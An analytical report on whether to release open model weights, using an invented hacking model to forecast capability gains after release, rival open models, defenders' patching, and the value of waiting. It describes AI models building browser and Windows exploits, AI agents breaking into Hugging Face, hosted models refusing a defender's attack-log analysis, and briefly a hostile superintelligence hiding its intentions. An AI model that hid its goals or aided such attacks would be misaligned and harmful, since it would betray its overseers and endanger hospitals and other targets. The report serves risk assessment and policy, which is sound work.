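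The division is rough. Biology depends on reasoning as well as knowledge, since planning an experiment and working out why it failed take a lot of reasoning, so delay is still a concern there. Graduate-level science questions also require both. They call for specialist knowledge, but the Hermes 4 model scored far higher on them when it reasoned first. The checkpoint study found little change on a similar test, perhaps because the leaderboard's way of scoring multiple-choice questions gave models less room to reason before answering. None of these studies followed a dangerous ability on one set of weights for several years, so the idea of two different delays is still a hypothesis.

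### A worked forecast

Suppose that the compute behind the strongest new models grows fivefold each year. A compute-equivalent gain *G* then corresponds to this many years of growth:

years = ln *G* / ln 5.

If training compute grows fivefold each year, a gain of 5 equals one year of growth, and a gain of 20 equals 3.00 / 1.61, or about 1.9 years. If a released model eventually gains 20-fold on some task, it will perform there like a model that developers would otherwise have reached about 1.9 years later by spending more on training. This is not an estimate of when the gain will arrive. The result also depends on the assumed growth rate. If compute only triples each year, gains of 5 and 20 equal 1.5 and 2.7 years.

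The hypothetical hacking model came out in March 2027, when it could break into 1 of 20 practice networks. A forecast for September 2028 has an 18-month horizon. The 1 in 20 result already reflects the best tools and the most attempts the testers could manage, so the forecast counts only gains beyond that.

New methods might add nothing, as on most benchmarks in the checkpoint study, or a great deal, as in mathematics. The developer allows for a gain of between 1 and 20 times. Its central guess is 5 because hacking depends on reasoning.

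Cheaper computing adds to the gain even without new techniques. If the price of running the model falls to a third each year, the same money buys about five times as many attempts after 18 months. Davidson and colleagues report a measurement from AlphaCode, a programming model that generates many candidate solutions and selects the most promising. Producing 1,000 times as many candidates gave a gain of more than 100. If the same power law holds for smaller increases, five times as many would give a gain of about 3. This estimate rests on one result from one programming benchmark, and it applies only where the attacker can tell a success from a failure.

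Simply multiplying the gains in the table above would be wrong. Multiplying over 20 for tools, over 9 for step-by-step prompting and over 26 for a trained checker gives about 4,700, equal to more than five years of growth at the fivefold rate. Nobody measured that combination, and the three figures come from different models and tasks. Two enhancements may also correct the same mistakes, so that the second adds little. On a benchmark of school mathematics, fine-tuning gave Minerva an estimated gain of 5, and adding a majority vote among many answers raised it only to 6. AlphaCode's developers added six techniques one at a time to a small model. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six lowered it slightly. Davidson's team suspects that returns generally diminish, though it had too few studies of combinations to test this. On university-level science problems,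 however, the vote raised Minerva's estimated gain from 67 to 2,400, so returns can also increase if that estimate is right.

The developer can at least bound the combined gain, which should be no lower than the larger of the two separate gains and is unlikely to be much above their product.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from new methods by September 2028 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Gain from cheaper running | 1 | 3 | 5 |
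| Plausible combined range | 1 | 5 to 15 | 20 to 100 |
| Figure used | 1 | 8 | 40 |
| Years of growth in training compute | 0 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The last step is to convert compute back into the number of networks broken into. Suppose the developer also hosts a larger model, trained with eight times the compute, which breaks into 6 of the 20 networks with the same tools. The central forecast is therefore 6. The low forecast is 1, the release-day score. The high forecast would require a model trained with 40 times the compute, and none exists in March 2027. Extending the curve from the developer's smaller models would help little, because they all score zero or one. The developer can therefore say only that the high forecast is above 6.

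In the invented case, the true figure in September 2028 was 9, above the central forecast but inside the range. One such miss is weak evidence that the forecast was biased. If the developer made the same forecast for ten releases and the results were consistently above the central forecast, it would know that 5 was too low a guess for new methods, and by how much. It could also use that record to set the size of a safety buffer, the gap left below a dangerous level to allow for later gains.

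## Estimating what rival models and defenders will have done by then

In March 2027, the developer of the invented hacking model forecast that the model would break into 6 of 20 practice networks by September 2028. By then, criminals will have other open models to choose from, and hospitals will have changed their software. The developer has to estimate both changes to judge how much harm its own release would cause.

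### Marginal risk on a later date

To measure marginal risk, or what a release adds, one compares two versions of the same month, one in which the developer published the weights and one in which it did not:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

The second term covers everything else an attacker could use, including older open models, hosted models with weak filters, search engines and hired experts. A test on release day helps only with the first month's comparison, and both terms will have changed by the later months that matter.

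One good argument for judging a model by its present ability is that developers keep publishing better open models, and attackers will switch to them. By the time somebody learns how to get much more out of the old weights, few attackers will still want them. If a better open model comes out before those gains do, the gains add almost nothing to what attackers can do.

The worked forecast supports the argument. Its central estimate was a gain equivalent to 8 times the training compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a new open model published in September 2028 would have about 11 times the compute of one from March 2027 (5^1.5). The newer model would therefore start ahead of the older one, even after the older one's gains, and its users could improve it further with most of the same new methods. DeepSeek's reasoning model overtook Llama 3.1 405B in roughly this way.

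### How quickly open models replace one another

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Comparing the ECI scores and release dates of open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long each one stayed ahead.

| Open-weight model | Released | ECI score | Next model to pass it | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
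| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | Qwen3-235B | 2 months |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 version | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 2 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | Under 3 months |

The uncertainty around each score spans about ten points, so some of these changes in the lead may not be real. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, led Qwen3 by less than one point. Still, there is a clear pattern of a stronger open model appearing every few months.

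A general index can hide differences on the tasks that matter. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, scored 140.8, below DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, which were already available, so judged by the index alone the release added nothing. But the maliciously trained version had a small lead in biology that a general score would not have shown, though that lead may be partly an artefact of how OpenAI tested it.

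### How far open models trail closed ones

The best closed models today are a rough guide to what open models will be able to do later, so the gap between the two helps forecast the next open releases. In 2024, the NTIA recommended using closed models as a "leading indicator" in this way.

The gap between open and closed models is usually measured in time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts the months between the release of an open model and that of the first closed model to score at least as high. By that measure, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 trailed by 3.4 months in June 2026, because it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March. A short lag doesn't mean that open models have caught up, though. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used for the comparison, while the best closed model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60.

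Official testers have published their own estimates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported its first public comparison in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). In the United States, CAISI examined DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and GLM-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Epoch AI's latest figure, from October, is on its *Open-weight models* page.

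| Estimate | Open model | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five areas combined | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
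| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of tests. AISI used 70 short hacking tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. It also used simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One of these requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks. It also did little to draw out the open models' best performance, so it probably slightly overestimates how far they lag.

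Public benchmarks can make a rival model look stronger than it is. Z.AI placed its GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private so that no developer could train on the questions. SaferAI's evaluation, covered in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, put the same model a few months behind the best closed models in ability and much further behind in safety.

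The lag between closed and open models was probably longer in the past. Organisations that wrote to the NTIA for its 2024 report mostly put it between 6 and 18 months, and one calculated that an open model had taken about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2. They used different methods, so the trend is less certain than it looks. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 with its own tests, which is better evidence that the lag has narrowed.

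A developer can predict its rivals by assuming that open models trail the best closed model by four to eight months. If the best closed model breaks into 8 of the 20 practice networks in March 2027, some open model will probably do the same by the end of that year. The developer's own weights, which have a central forecast of 6 networks for September 2028, would then add nothing to what that open model can do in the last nine months of the forecast.

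### Where replacement fails as a reply

A release is hardest to excuse on the grounds that rivals will release similar models anyway when it is at the open frontier, meaning the model is better at a dangerous task than any earlier open model. Until a rival matches it, everything it adds is new. GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent case. Anthropic tested it on a benchmark of flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and reported that it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model from April 2026, built 56, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. On another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 never did.

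Anthropic competes with open models, but Z.AI's own results support Anthropic's position. Z.AI scored GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, which suggests that the two sets of figures are roughly comparable. It had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2%. AISI warned in its July comparison that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. On this one benchmark, an open model nearly did so within about five months of Mythos Preview.

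A rival may catch up with a released model within a few months. If it does, the improvements made to the released model before then matter most. The developer should forecast its model's ability at three and six months as well as at eighteen, because a method that improves the model in the third month may do more harm than a much better one found after a rival has replaced the model.

Replacement also fails if other developers stop publishing. All five models in the table of successive open releases came from three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI). A change in these firms' plans or access to chips could interrupt the sequence. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the US Commerce Department considered in 2025 adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, told the NTIA that funding for such models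 can disappear if a few rich backers change their minds. Some companies have already held back stronger models. Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, both from spring 2026, as available only through an API, although both companies became known partly for publishing weights.

Developers and governments are also most likely to stop open releases when models have become alarming, for instance after a serious attack. The last model published before the halt would then remain the best open model available for years, while people went on improving it. A developer that expects a better open model to replace its own because that has always happened so far is assuming that the future will be safe enough for releases to continue, which is uncertain.

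Hardware is the remaining exception, because an attacker with a home computer can't switch to a model that needs a data centre. In August 2025 Epoch estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI of up to a year earlier. That lag is longer than the four to eight months for open models of any size, so a strong small model may go unmatched for longer. Running costs matter even among large models. AISI estimated the cost of one long attack on a simulated network at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make almost 39 attempts with DeepSeek, the weaker model, for the price of one with GLM, and repeated attempts are especially valuable in hacking. A developer therefore has to compare its model with rivals of similar size and running cost as well as with the best open model overall.

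### How the baseline drifts

Suppose a government lets developers openly release any model that breaks into at most one more practice network than the best existing open model, which breaks into 2 of 20. Every three months, a developer releases a model that breaks into one more. To estimate the harm, suppose criminals attack 40 hospitals a year with the best open model and succeed at the same rate as the model does on the practice networks.

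| | Best open model before | New model | Added by this release | Added by all releases so far | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Fourth release | 5 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Eighth release | 9 | 10 | 1 | 8 | 20 |

Each developer can truthfully report that its model adds one network, or two successful attacks a year, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. After two years the number of successful attacks has risen from 4 a year to 20, though no developer has broken the rule. OpenAI's researchers gave a similar warning about gpt-oss.

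The baseline, meaning the harm expected without the new release, also rises as people find better methods for improving older open models. Those weights are already public and can't be recalled, so a developer can fairly leave that harm out of its own share. But rivals could still decide not to publish their future models. If a developer treats those releases as certain, its estimate of its own contribution can fall to zero even when its decision matters.

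Suppose the best open model breaks into 5 networks, and three companies each have a new model that breaks into 10. Each company expects the other two to publish, so each estimates that its own release adds nothing. All three publish, and the best open model now breaks into 10 networks. The three estimates add up to zero, but the releases together added five networks. A company that withheld its model alone would have prevented little, but an agreement among all three to withhold could have prevented the increase.

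Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models whose dangerous abilities approach or match the current frontier, to avoid burdening the many weaker open models. This is a sensible way to allocate limited attention, but a model that falls within the scope this year might fall outside it two years later with the same abilities, because the frontier has moved. Anyone using such a rule should also keep a fixed baseline, such as the best open model on a given date, and report the increase in dangerous abilities over that baseline alongside the increase over the latest rival. Comparing against the fixed baseline shows whether a series of small additions has become a large one, though not how much a developer's own release adds.

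### Software flaws and the time it takes to fix them

The faster defenders can act, the more they can reduce harm from published weights in the months or years after release. By AISI's figures, organisations with access to the best closed models have roughly four to seven months to find and repair flaws before open models with similar abilities arrive.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used that time to search its code with Anthropic's model. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and better techniques for steering them and filtering their results, so elicitation helps defenders as well as attackers. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* is more optimistic and predicts that defenders can now win "decisively". That may prove true for a well-staffed company with privileged access to a strong model, but many of the software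 projects that hospitals depend on have neither the staff nor the access.

Finding a flaw also doesn't protect users until they install the fix. Once a company publishes a fix, attackers can study the changed code to find the flaw and target people who haven't updated. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months for this reason. Skilled engineers used to need a lot of time to turn a fix into an attack. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes by itself. From 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without access to the source code, it built 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

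Researchers at Epoch repeated the Firefox attack with published weights. They gave GLM-5.3 a version of the browser and access to the public code changes made after that version. The model picked out the security fixes and combined several flaws into an attack that could read any file on the computer of a victim who opened a web page. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop, according to iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian-language news report. Epoch estimated that each cost about $1,000. The model also had to rediscover an unpublished flaw each time to escape the browser's protective layers. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, after Epoch reported it.

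The same method failed against Chrome even after Epoch had spent about $100,000, though Epoch warned that a better model might succeed. A single figure for "defence" would therefore not have described both browsers, even in the same months. Z.AI's collection of flaws suggests how much repair work may be waiting. Of the 2,436 flaws it reported across 269 open-source projects, only 53 were public when it announced GLM-5.3, and it was still notifying projects about thousands of others.

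The accuracy of a forecast of hacking ability depends partly on how many flaws defenders repair in the meantime. The 20 practice networks contain the flaws that hospitals had in March 2027. If hospitals have repaired half of those flaws by September 2028, a model that breaks into 9 of the practice networks may break into a far smaller share of real ones. If they have repaired few, the forecast still holds. But repairing known flaws doesn't remove the model's skill at finding new ones, which people can keep using against software written after the release. To forecast for a later date, testers would ideally update the practice networks to match the defences they expect by then.

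### The companies' claim that defenders need open weights

More than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's July 2026 letter by 3 August. The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, and that open models let many separate teams find and repair flaws.

The strongest evidence for them comes from Hugging Face, which also signed. After AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026, the company wanted to analyse the records of the attack, which covered more than 17,000 actions. This meant sending a model large amounts of real attack commands and harmful code, and the safeguards on hosted models blocked these requests, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours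 work that it says would normally take days. None of the attackers' data, including the passwords and keys in it, left the company. SC Media reported that Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a model of this kind tested and ready before they need it.

The incident shows that defenders sometimes need a capable model that won't refuse and that they can run themselves, but not that they need every new frontier model. GLM-5.2 had been public for about a month, and Hugging Face might have managed with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was older and a little weaker at hacking. A developer that discounts the harm from a release because attackers could have used another model should discount the benefit to defenders for the same reason.

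Mozilla signed the letter too, but it did the Firefox work with a closed model. It needed a strong model and permission to use it for security research, and a developer can provide both without publishing the weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic now require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Registration helps a large company that prepares in advance, but it may be little use to a small one that hasn't registered when it discovers a break-in, or that can't legally send its data outside the company.

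So the claim holds best for open models somewhat behind the frontier, which defenders can keep on hand. It holds less well for a release that lets attackers exploit flaws most defenders haven't yet fixed. The Firefox experiment is an example of the second case, even though the same weights could help Mozilla find those flaws.

### Harms that no update can fix

A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, but a vaccine against a new pathogen may take years to develop. Other defences, such as screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks early, work against many pathogens, but governments have to build them beforehand.

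Biological ability in published weights loses its value to attackers more slowly than the ability to attack software. A particular software attack stops working once enough people have installed the patch, but a method for making a pathogen works for as long as people remain vulnerable to the pathogen. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. This is only weak evidence about how much such a model could help an attacker, because CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, and trained refusals are easy to remove from open weights.

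Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, has argued that defenders will have overwhelming help by the time open models become dangerous. He told a critic that a terrorist group using an open model in 2028 would probably face vastly more capable closed systems working for governments, which would discover the plot or limit the damage, though he was not confident of this. The critic responded in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post from February 2026, that such protection would require surveillance of people using open models all over the world, which few AI leaders support and no country could set up alone in time.

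The critic's argument is more convincing for the next few years. Kokotajlo's defence depends on closed systems being far ahead of open ones and on governments already using them, but the measured gap is four to eight months. A much wider gap would strengthen his argument, but a developer can't count on that when it releases weights.

A developer that delays releasing a model's weights by four months gives Mozilla time to ship several new versions of Firefox. If vaccines and monitoring for biological threats take years, the same delay achieves little, because a rival's model will arrive long before the defences are ready. One company's delay then matters less for biology than for hacking, even though the possible harm is greater. A joint delay by several developers would matter much more, because it could last until the defences are ready.

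### What the estimate should contain

An estimate of marginal risk needs a date, a list of rival models, the hardware that attackers are likely to have, and the expected state of defence. Without the date, nobody can check the estimate or tell which rivals belong on the list. The list should give each rival's name and version, and testers should give the rivals the same malicious training and tools as the new model. For the hacking model, a completed estimate from March 2027 might look like this.

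| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 30 September 2028, with earlier estimates for June and September 2027 |
| This model | 6 of 20 networks |
| Best open model already public, with the same later methods | 5 of 20 |
| Best open model if rivals keep publishing | 10 of 20 or more |
| Best rival that runs on one graphics card, as this model does | 3 of 20 |
| Best open model on the fixed reference date, January 2027 | 2 of 20 on that date |
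| Defence | Half of hospitals install urgent repairs within 30 days, and the rest take longer |

The added ability in September 2028 is then zero if rivals keep publishing and one network if they stop. For attackers with a single graphics card, the added ability is three networks unless a better small model appears first. The developer should keep these estimates separate, since an average would hide the case in which open releases stop. It should also give its evidence for any rival release it relies on, such as a published schedule or a record of regular releases, and state whether that company would be likely to publish if everyone else held back.

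The entry for defence should also be specific enough to check. For example, it could estimate the share of hospitals that will install urgent security patches within 30 days, rather than say that "hospitals will improve". For a biological risk, it would cover which countermeasures exist, how long it would take to make more, and how many suppliers screen DNA orders. If nobody has measured these things, the developer should record that and not lower its estimate of harm to account for defences that may not exist.

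## Choosing the standard: present capability, eventual capability or the value of waiting

The developer of the hypothetical hacking model now has estimates of what its weights can do in March 2027, what they may do by September 2028, and what rivals and defenders may have done by then. It still needs a rule for deciding whether to publish, and different rules can lead to opposite decisions from the same estimates.

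### Four rules

Most positions in the debate come down to one of these rules, or a mixture of them.

1. Release-day rule: estimate the harm people could do with the weights and the methods of release day, subtract the harm they could do that day without the weights, and publish if the difference is below a chosen limit.
2. Worst-case rule: choose a horizon, such as eighteen months, and a level of dangerous capability. Publish only if the most that any plausible attacker could get from the weights within the horizon stays below that level.
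3. Expected-risk rule: for each month up to the horizon, estimate the average harm with the release and without it, allowing for possible gains, rival releases and changes in defence. Publish if the expected benefits over those months exceed the added harm.
4. Waiting rule: compare the value of publishing now with the value of holding the weights for a stated time, learning more, and then choosing. Publish now only if that is worth at least as much.

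The worst-case rule depends only on what the weights can do, so neither a rival's better model nor the benefits of publishing can change its result. The release-day rule accounts for rivals but not for anything that happens after publication. The expected-risk rule accounts for both rivals and later gains, but it assumes the developer must decide today.

For the hacking model, suppose that the developer sets the dangerous level at 8 of the 20 practice networks.

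| Rule | Estimates it uses | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Release-day | 1 network, against 2 for the best open model in January 2027 | Publish |
| Worst-case | A high forecast above 6 networks, with no known ceiling | Hold |
| Expected-risk | 6 networks, against 10 if rivals keep publishing and 5 if they stop | Probably publish, unless many attackers have only one graphics card |
| Waiting | The same, plus what some months of further testing would reveal | Depends on the tests |

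The worst-case rule blocks the release because the developer had no model strong enough to show what a fortyfold gain would mean, so it could not put a ceiling on its high forecast. Another developer with a larger model for comparison might have found a ceiling of 7 and published the same weights. Withholding weights out of ignorance is easier to defend when the risk is a pathogen than when it is a flaw that hospitals can repair.

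The worst-case rule also asks for more than OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, which did not look beyond the methods of release day.

### Why the chance to wait is worth something

The reasoning behind the waiting rule comes from economists' work on roads and forests. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners who keep the forest can still build the road if they later learn that the forest is worth little, but planners who build the road cannot restore the forest if they learn that people valued it highly. A planner who replaces the forest's uncertain value with its average overlooks this difference, and so chooses the irreversible option too often. Henry showed that this holds even for planners who are neutral about risk, meaning they care only about average results.

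Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached the same conclusion about developing natural land. Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Environmental economists often call it "quasi-option value" because they already used "option value" for something else.

According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, waiting has this value only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and delay offers a chance to learn. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes the idea in legal terms as paying a premium to preserve the present situation and stay flexible while new information arrives.

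Irreversibility alone is not a decisive reason to wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974) wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which one then weighs against its costs as usual. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defended the 1974 result against a critic and stressed that immediate development can still be right.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer can publish a model now or one period later. Publication brings benefits worth 10 in each period. There is a 15% chance that people will find a way to make the weights dangerous, in which case they cause harm worth 100 in the second period. Otherwise they cause none. If the developer waits, it learns which case is true before choosing again.

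Publishing now is worth

10 + 10 − 0.15 × 100 = 5.

If the developer waits, it gets nothing in the first period. In the second, it publishes if the weights have turned out to be harmless and keeps them private if they haven't. Waiting is therefore worth

0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 0 = 8.5.

So the developer should wait, even though publishing now has a positive expected value and would pass the expected-risk rule. The advantage of waiting comes entirely from learning. A developer that learned nothing while waiting would face an expected loss of 5 from publishing in the second period (10 − 15), so it would never publish, and waiting would be worth 0.

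The option value in this example depends on the definition. Fisher and Hanemann take the difference between holding with learning and holding without it, which is 8.5, and treat it as a tax on the irreversible choice. Publishing now is then worth 5 − 8.5 = −3.5, which is less than 0, so the developer waits. The OECD compares waiting with the best choice available to someone who cannot wait, which gives 8.5 − 5 = 3.5. Both definitions lead to the same decision, but the OECD's figure is more useful for setting a budget because it is the most the developer should pay for tests that would make the delay informative.

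The comparison simplifies to one condition. Let *p* be the chance of harm, *H* its size, and *b* the benefit in each period. Waiting is better when

*p* × (*H* − *b*) > *b*.

The left side is the gain from waiting, which is the net harm avoided if the model proves dangerous, multiplied by the chance that it does. If the model proves harmless, the developer publishes in the second period anyway, so that case adds nothing to the gain. The right side is the benefit lost in the first period by waiting. Here the gain is 0.15 × 90 = 13.5 and the loss is 10. At these values, waiting is right whenever the chance of harm is above about 11%.

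### Adding a rival

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival will publish an equally capable model in the second period, whatever the developer does. If the rival publishes, the public would get the second period's benefits and harms from the rival's model, so the developer's release would change only the first period.

| | Rival publishes | Rival does not publish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
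| Publish now | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Wait | 0 | 8.5 | 4.25 |

Publishing now is better. To find the turning point, let *r* be the chance that the rival publishes. Publishing now is worth 10*r* + 5(1 − *r*), or 5 + 5*r*, and waiting is worth 8.5(1 − *r*). These are equal when 13.5*r* = 3.5, so *r* is about 0.26. The developer should publish if the chance of a rival release is above about 26% and wait if it is below that.

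That figure is specific to these numbers. With a rival, the condition for waiting becomes (1 − *r*) × *p* × (*H* − *b*) > *b*, which gives very different turning points for other harms:

| Chance of harm | Size of harm | Wait if the rival's chance of publishing is below |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 50 | Never wait |
| 15% | 100 | 26% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 80% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 90% |

When the possible harm is very large, a likely release by a rival is a much weaker reason to publish. But this result depends heavily on a probability that nobody can estimate well. If the chance of the largest harm were 0.1% instead of 1%, waiting would not be worthwhile even without a rival, because the expected gain from waiting (0.001 × 9,990 = 9.99) would be slightly less than the 10 lost by waiting. A developer that reports only its best guess of this probability conceals how much the decision depends on it.

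The table also gives the rival the same probability of publishing a dangerous model as a harmless one. But a careful rival might also learn that the model is dangerous and hold back. Suppose it publishes with a probability of 50% if the model is harmless but only 10% if it is dangerous. Publishing now is then worth 2.1 and waiting is worth 4.25, so the developer should wait. The decision depends on the chance that the rival would publish even if the model proved dangerous, because only then would the developer's delay achieve nothing. A record of regular past releases is poor evidence of this chance, because most of those models weren't dangerous.

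### What waiting has to teach

The example makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Someone can measure benefits and harms on one scale, and those in the second period count as much as those in the first.
- The harm arises only in the second period, and is the same whether the weights came out then or earlier.
- The rival's model is equal in every respect, including the hardware it needs.
- The developer gets no benefit from the model while it waits.
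- Waiting reveals for certain whether the harm is real.

The last assumption matters most. Suppose instead that waiting exposes a real danger with probability *s* and never raises a false alarm. If the developer publishes in the second period unless it has seen the danger, waiting is worth 8.5 − 13.5(1 − *s*). Without a rival, waiting beats publishing now only if *s* is above about 74%. Even if *s* is 90%, waiting is justified only if the rival's chance of publishing is below about 18%.

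The most likely danger from open weights is a method that nobody has invented yet, and waiting alone may not reveal it soon enough. The worked solutions that could have turned Llama 3.1 405B into a reasoning model appeared about seven months after its release, so a four-month delay in 2024 would have missed them. But the lead among open models has recently changed every two to four months, so after seven months a rival would probably have published something better. Waiting is most useful when a model is well ahead of its open rivals at a dangerous task and a specific experiment could settle the doubt within weeks. For example, the developer of the hacking model could retest it with each new public agent program for four months and publish if it still broke into no more than 3 of the 20 networks. A delay without such a plan postpones the benefits of release and has no option value.

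Publishing might also be the only way for the developer to learn. Fisher and Hanemann call this "dependent learning", and agree that it strengthens the case for at least some development. Their example is oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. By contrast, scientists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without anyone clearing the land.

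A developer can learn what a model's weights make possible both by releasing them and by waiting. Thousands of outsiders will try things that the developer's own team would never think of, but only after they have the weights. Their work on older open models, however, shows what methods might do to a new one, and the developer can apply those methods privately. Fisher and Hanemann also ask how much development it takes to get the information. For weights, publishing a small version of the model might serve the same purpose as drilling an exploratory well, though later methods can improve a small model less than they would a large one.

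*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends learning from releases on a much larger scale. The blogger expects governments to ignore warnings and react hard after a first small disaster, and would therefore campaign in advance only against dangers for which that reaction would come too late. The blogger counts a hostile superintelligent AI among these, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready, but not hacking, because attacks would cause some billions of dollars in damage and governments would then ban open weights. The blogger also argues that a small bioterrorist attack would come first and serve as a warning, because the median death toll in a list of non-state attacks is zero and AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective.

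The blogger concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that none might occur between the twofold and thousandfold stages. A ban after the first attack would also not reach models already published. The argument therefore works only if danger grows mainly through new models rather than through new methods for old ones. The study of 7,000 checkpoints mostly supports the blogger on this point and the Hermes 4 results do not, but neither measured dangerous tasks.

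Delay can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD notes that postponing climate action avoids spending that may prove wasted but allows warming that may prove irreversible. Similarly, a clinic that goes without a useful model for a year cannot recover the benefits it missed. Even where option value applies, other factors may matter more. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuation of the forests right. A developer would probably do better to improve its estimates of benefit, harm and rival releases before refining its estimate of the value of waiting.

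### Safety buffers and current practice

Few organisations calculate anything like this. The most common way to allow for later gains is to leave a safety margin. Davidson and colleagues recommend one and cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a dangerous task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and was treated as reaching the threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

A buffer of this kind leaves room for methods to improve after release, but the 10% and 50% marks aren't derived from any forecast. Under the policy, a model that completes a task once in 100 attempts fails that task, although by the formula in Li and Liu's paper, moderately strong training (*d*/*β* = 4) could raise its success rate to about 36%. Lowering the pass mark makes no difference for a task that the model never completes.

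A developer can tie the buffer to its forecast by expressing it in training compute. In the invented case, a hosted model trained with eight times the new model's compute breaks into 6 networks. Suppose the developer considered 6 the dangerous level. To allow for its central forecast of an eightfold gain, it would publish only models trained with less than an eighth of the hosted model's compute, and the new model is exactly at that limit. To allow for the high forecast of a fortyfold gain, it would have to hold the new model back. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a buffer of 8 keeps open models about 1.3 years behind the first dangerous one, and a buffer of 40 about 2.3 years behind. Open models now trail by roughly four to eight months, so a buffer for the high forecast would make the gap several times longer.

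Davidson and colleagues add that a developer needs a smaller buffer if it monitors how people use the model and can restrict access or features when risks appear. A developer that publishes the weights cannot do this, so it needs the full buffer.

Most written policies are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria drawn largely from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two of the principles behind the criteria are relevant to later gains in capability. One is that thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. The other is that companies should keep checking that their safeguards work, because better agent programs can change the threat even when the model stays the same.

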